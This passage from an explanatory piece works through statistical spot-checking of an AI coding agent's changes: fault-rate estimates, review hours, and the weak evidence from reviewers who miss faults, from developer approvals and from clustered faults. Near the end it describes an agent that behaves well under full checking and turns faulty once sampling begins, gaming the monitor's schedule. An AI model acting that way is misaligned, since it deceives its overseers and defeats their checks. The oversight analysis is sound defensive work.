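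Halfway through the third month, after sampling 15 of the first 75 ordinary changes, the operator replaces the model. They read all 75 changes that the new model delivers and find a fault in the twentieth, which restarts the count. The last 55 are clean, so the operator needs five more clean changes before sampling can begin in the fourth month. The new model's expected fault rate is 2/77 (2.6%), which rises to 5.2% after correction. That is already below break-even, but the gap is small enough to be a good reason to finish the run first.

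| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes checked, of 150 | 78 | 34 | 90 |
| Payment and data changes checked, of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Irreversible changes checked, of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of checking | 21 | 14 | 23 |
| Expected fault rate in ordinary changes at month's end | 2.5% | 5.3% | 5.2% (new model) |

Checking everything would take 100 hours over the three months, while this schedule takes about 59. In the second month, the operator saves 19 hours by skipping 116 ordinary changes. At the 2.5% fault rate expected when the month began, about three of those changes are faulty, and reading all 116 would catch one or two of the faults. Missing those one or two wastes about seven hours on average, so the net saving is about 12 hours.

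Replacing the model adds another ten hours of review, because the operator reads 90 ordinary changes in the third month instead of 30. The new model may well justify the extra time. But an operator who switches to every new release may spend most of their time in full checking, and should include those hours when deciding whether to upgrade.

Less review is not justified for the payment and data changes. Even if all 120 checks over the three months had found no faults and the model had stayed the same, the expected fault rate would be 1.6%, about five times the break-even rate.

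### When a good record misleads

Clean checks by an inattentive reviewer are weak evidence that the work is sound. If the reviewer recognises only 10% of faulty changes, the expected fault rate after 60 clean checks is still about 16%. The break-even rule doesn't protect against this, because a reviewer who finds almost nothing makes ps small, so the check looks like a waste of time. It may well be one, but the right response is to improve the check rather than to trust the work.

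The operator therefore needs a separate measure of s, which planted faults or a second reader can provide. ASTM, a standards organisation, uses the term "checking inspection" for sampling items that someone has already inspected in full, to find out how well the inspectors did. In the shop, a colleague could reread one in five of the changes the operator has passed, without knowing the operator's opinion of them.

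Approvals are an even weaker basis for reducing checks. Hedwig, the coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, uses a developer's past approvals and denials to learn when to check in. For example, after five approvals of changes to a utility file, it is less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. That may suit the developer's preferences, but even if a perfect reader had carefully checked all five changes and found no faults, the expected fault rate would still be 14%. Hedwig still enforces hard limits whatever the developer has approved, and developers can withdraw permission for one part of a project without resetting the rest.

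A clean record is also weaker evidence of quality when faults cluster. If 60 checks provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and none finds a fault, the expected fault rate is 6.3% instead of 3.2%, barely below the break-even rate for ordinary changes. Sampling from many sessions helps, but not if quality varies unpredictably from day to day.

Boarnet and Powell simulated this problem with a common plan that skips testing most batches after six good ones. When quality was steady and acceptable, there were no bad batches to miss, and the plan cut testing by 87%. When quality drifted, the plan cut testing by 37%, and the share of bad batches accepted rose from 16% to 20%. When quality jumped around without a trend, that share rose from 30% to 80%. Their own method, which adjusts the testing rate to the estimated quality, had the same weakness. If the shop's faults seem to come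 and go without a pattern, a month with no faults found is a poor reason to check less the next month.

A record of honest mistakes is also weak evidence about an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching. Hryniewicz describes a worst case for Dodge's plan in which an all-knowing "evil demon" tries to outsmart the inspector. With the shop's numbers, the demon makes 60 sound changes during full checking, then makes every change faulty once sampling begins. A reader who recognises every fault and checks one change in five catches the demon after five faulty changes on average, four of which have gone through. Faulty changes that get through are then 4 in every 65 changes, or 6%, compared with a maximum of 1.2% when the fault rate is steady. If the reader recognises only half of the faults, they are 9 in every 70, or 13%.

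The demon can do this because it knows when sampling has begun. The operator should therefore keep the agent's instructions, memory and project files free of any information about when checks happen or which changes are checked. An agent might still guess the schedule from how often corrections come back, or hide faults in ways this reader never notices.

The 6% and 13% also count faults without measuring the damage they did, and an agent that meant harm would need only one well-placed change. After a clean record, the operator can spend less time looking for accidents, but shouldn't relax access limits, deny rules or log protection on that basis.
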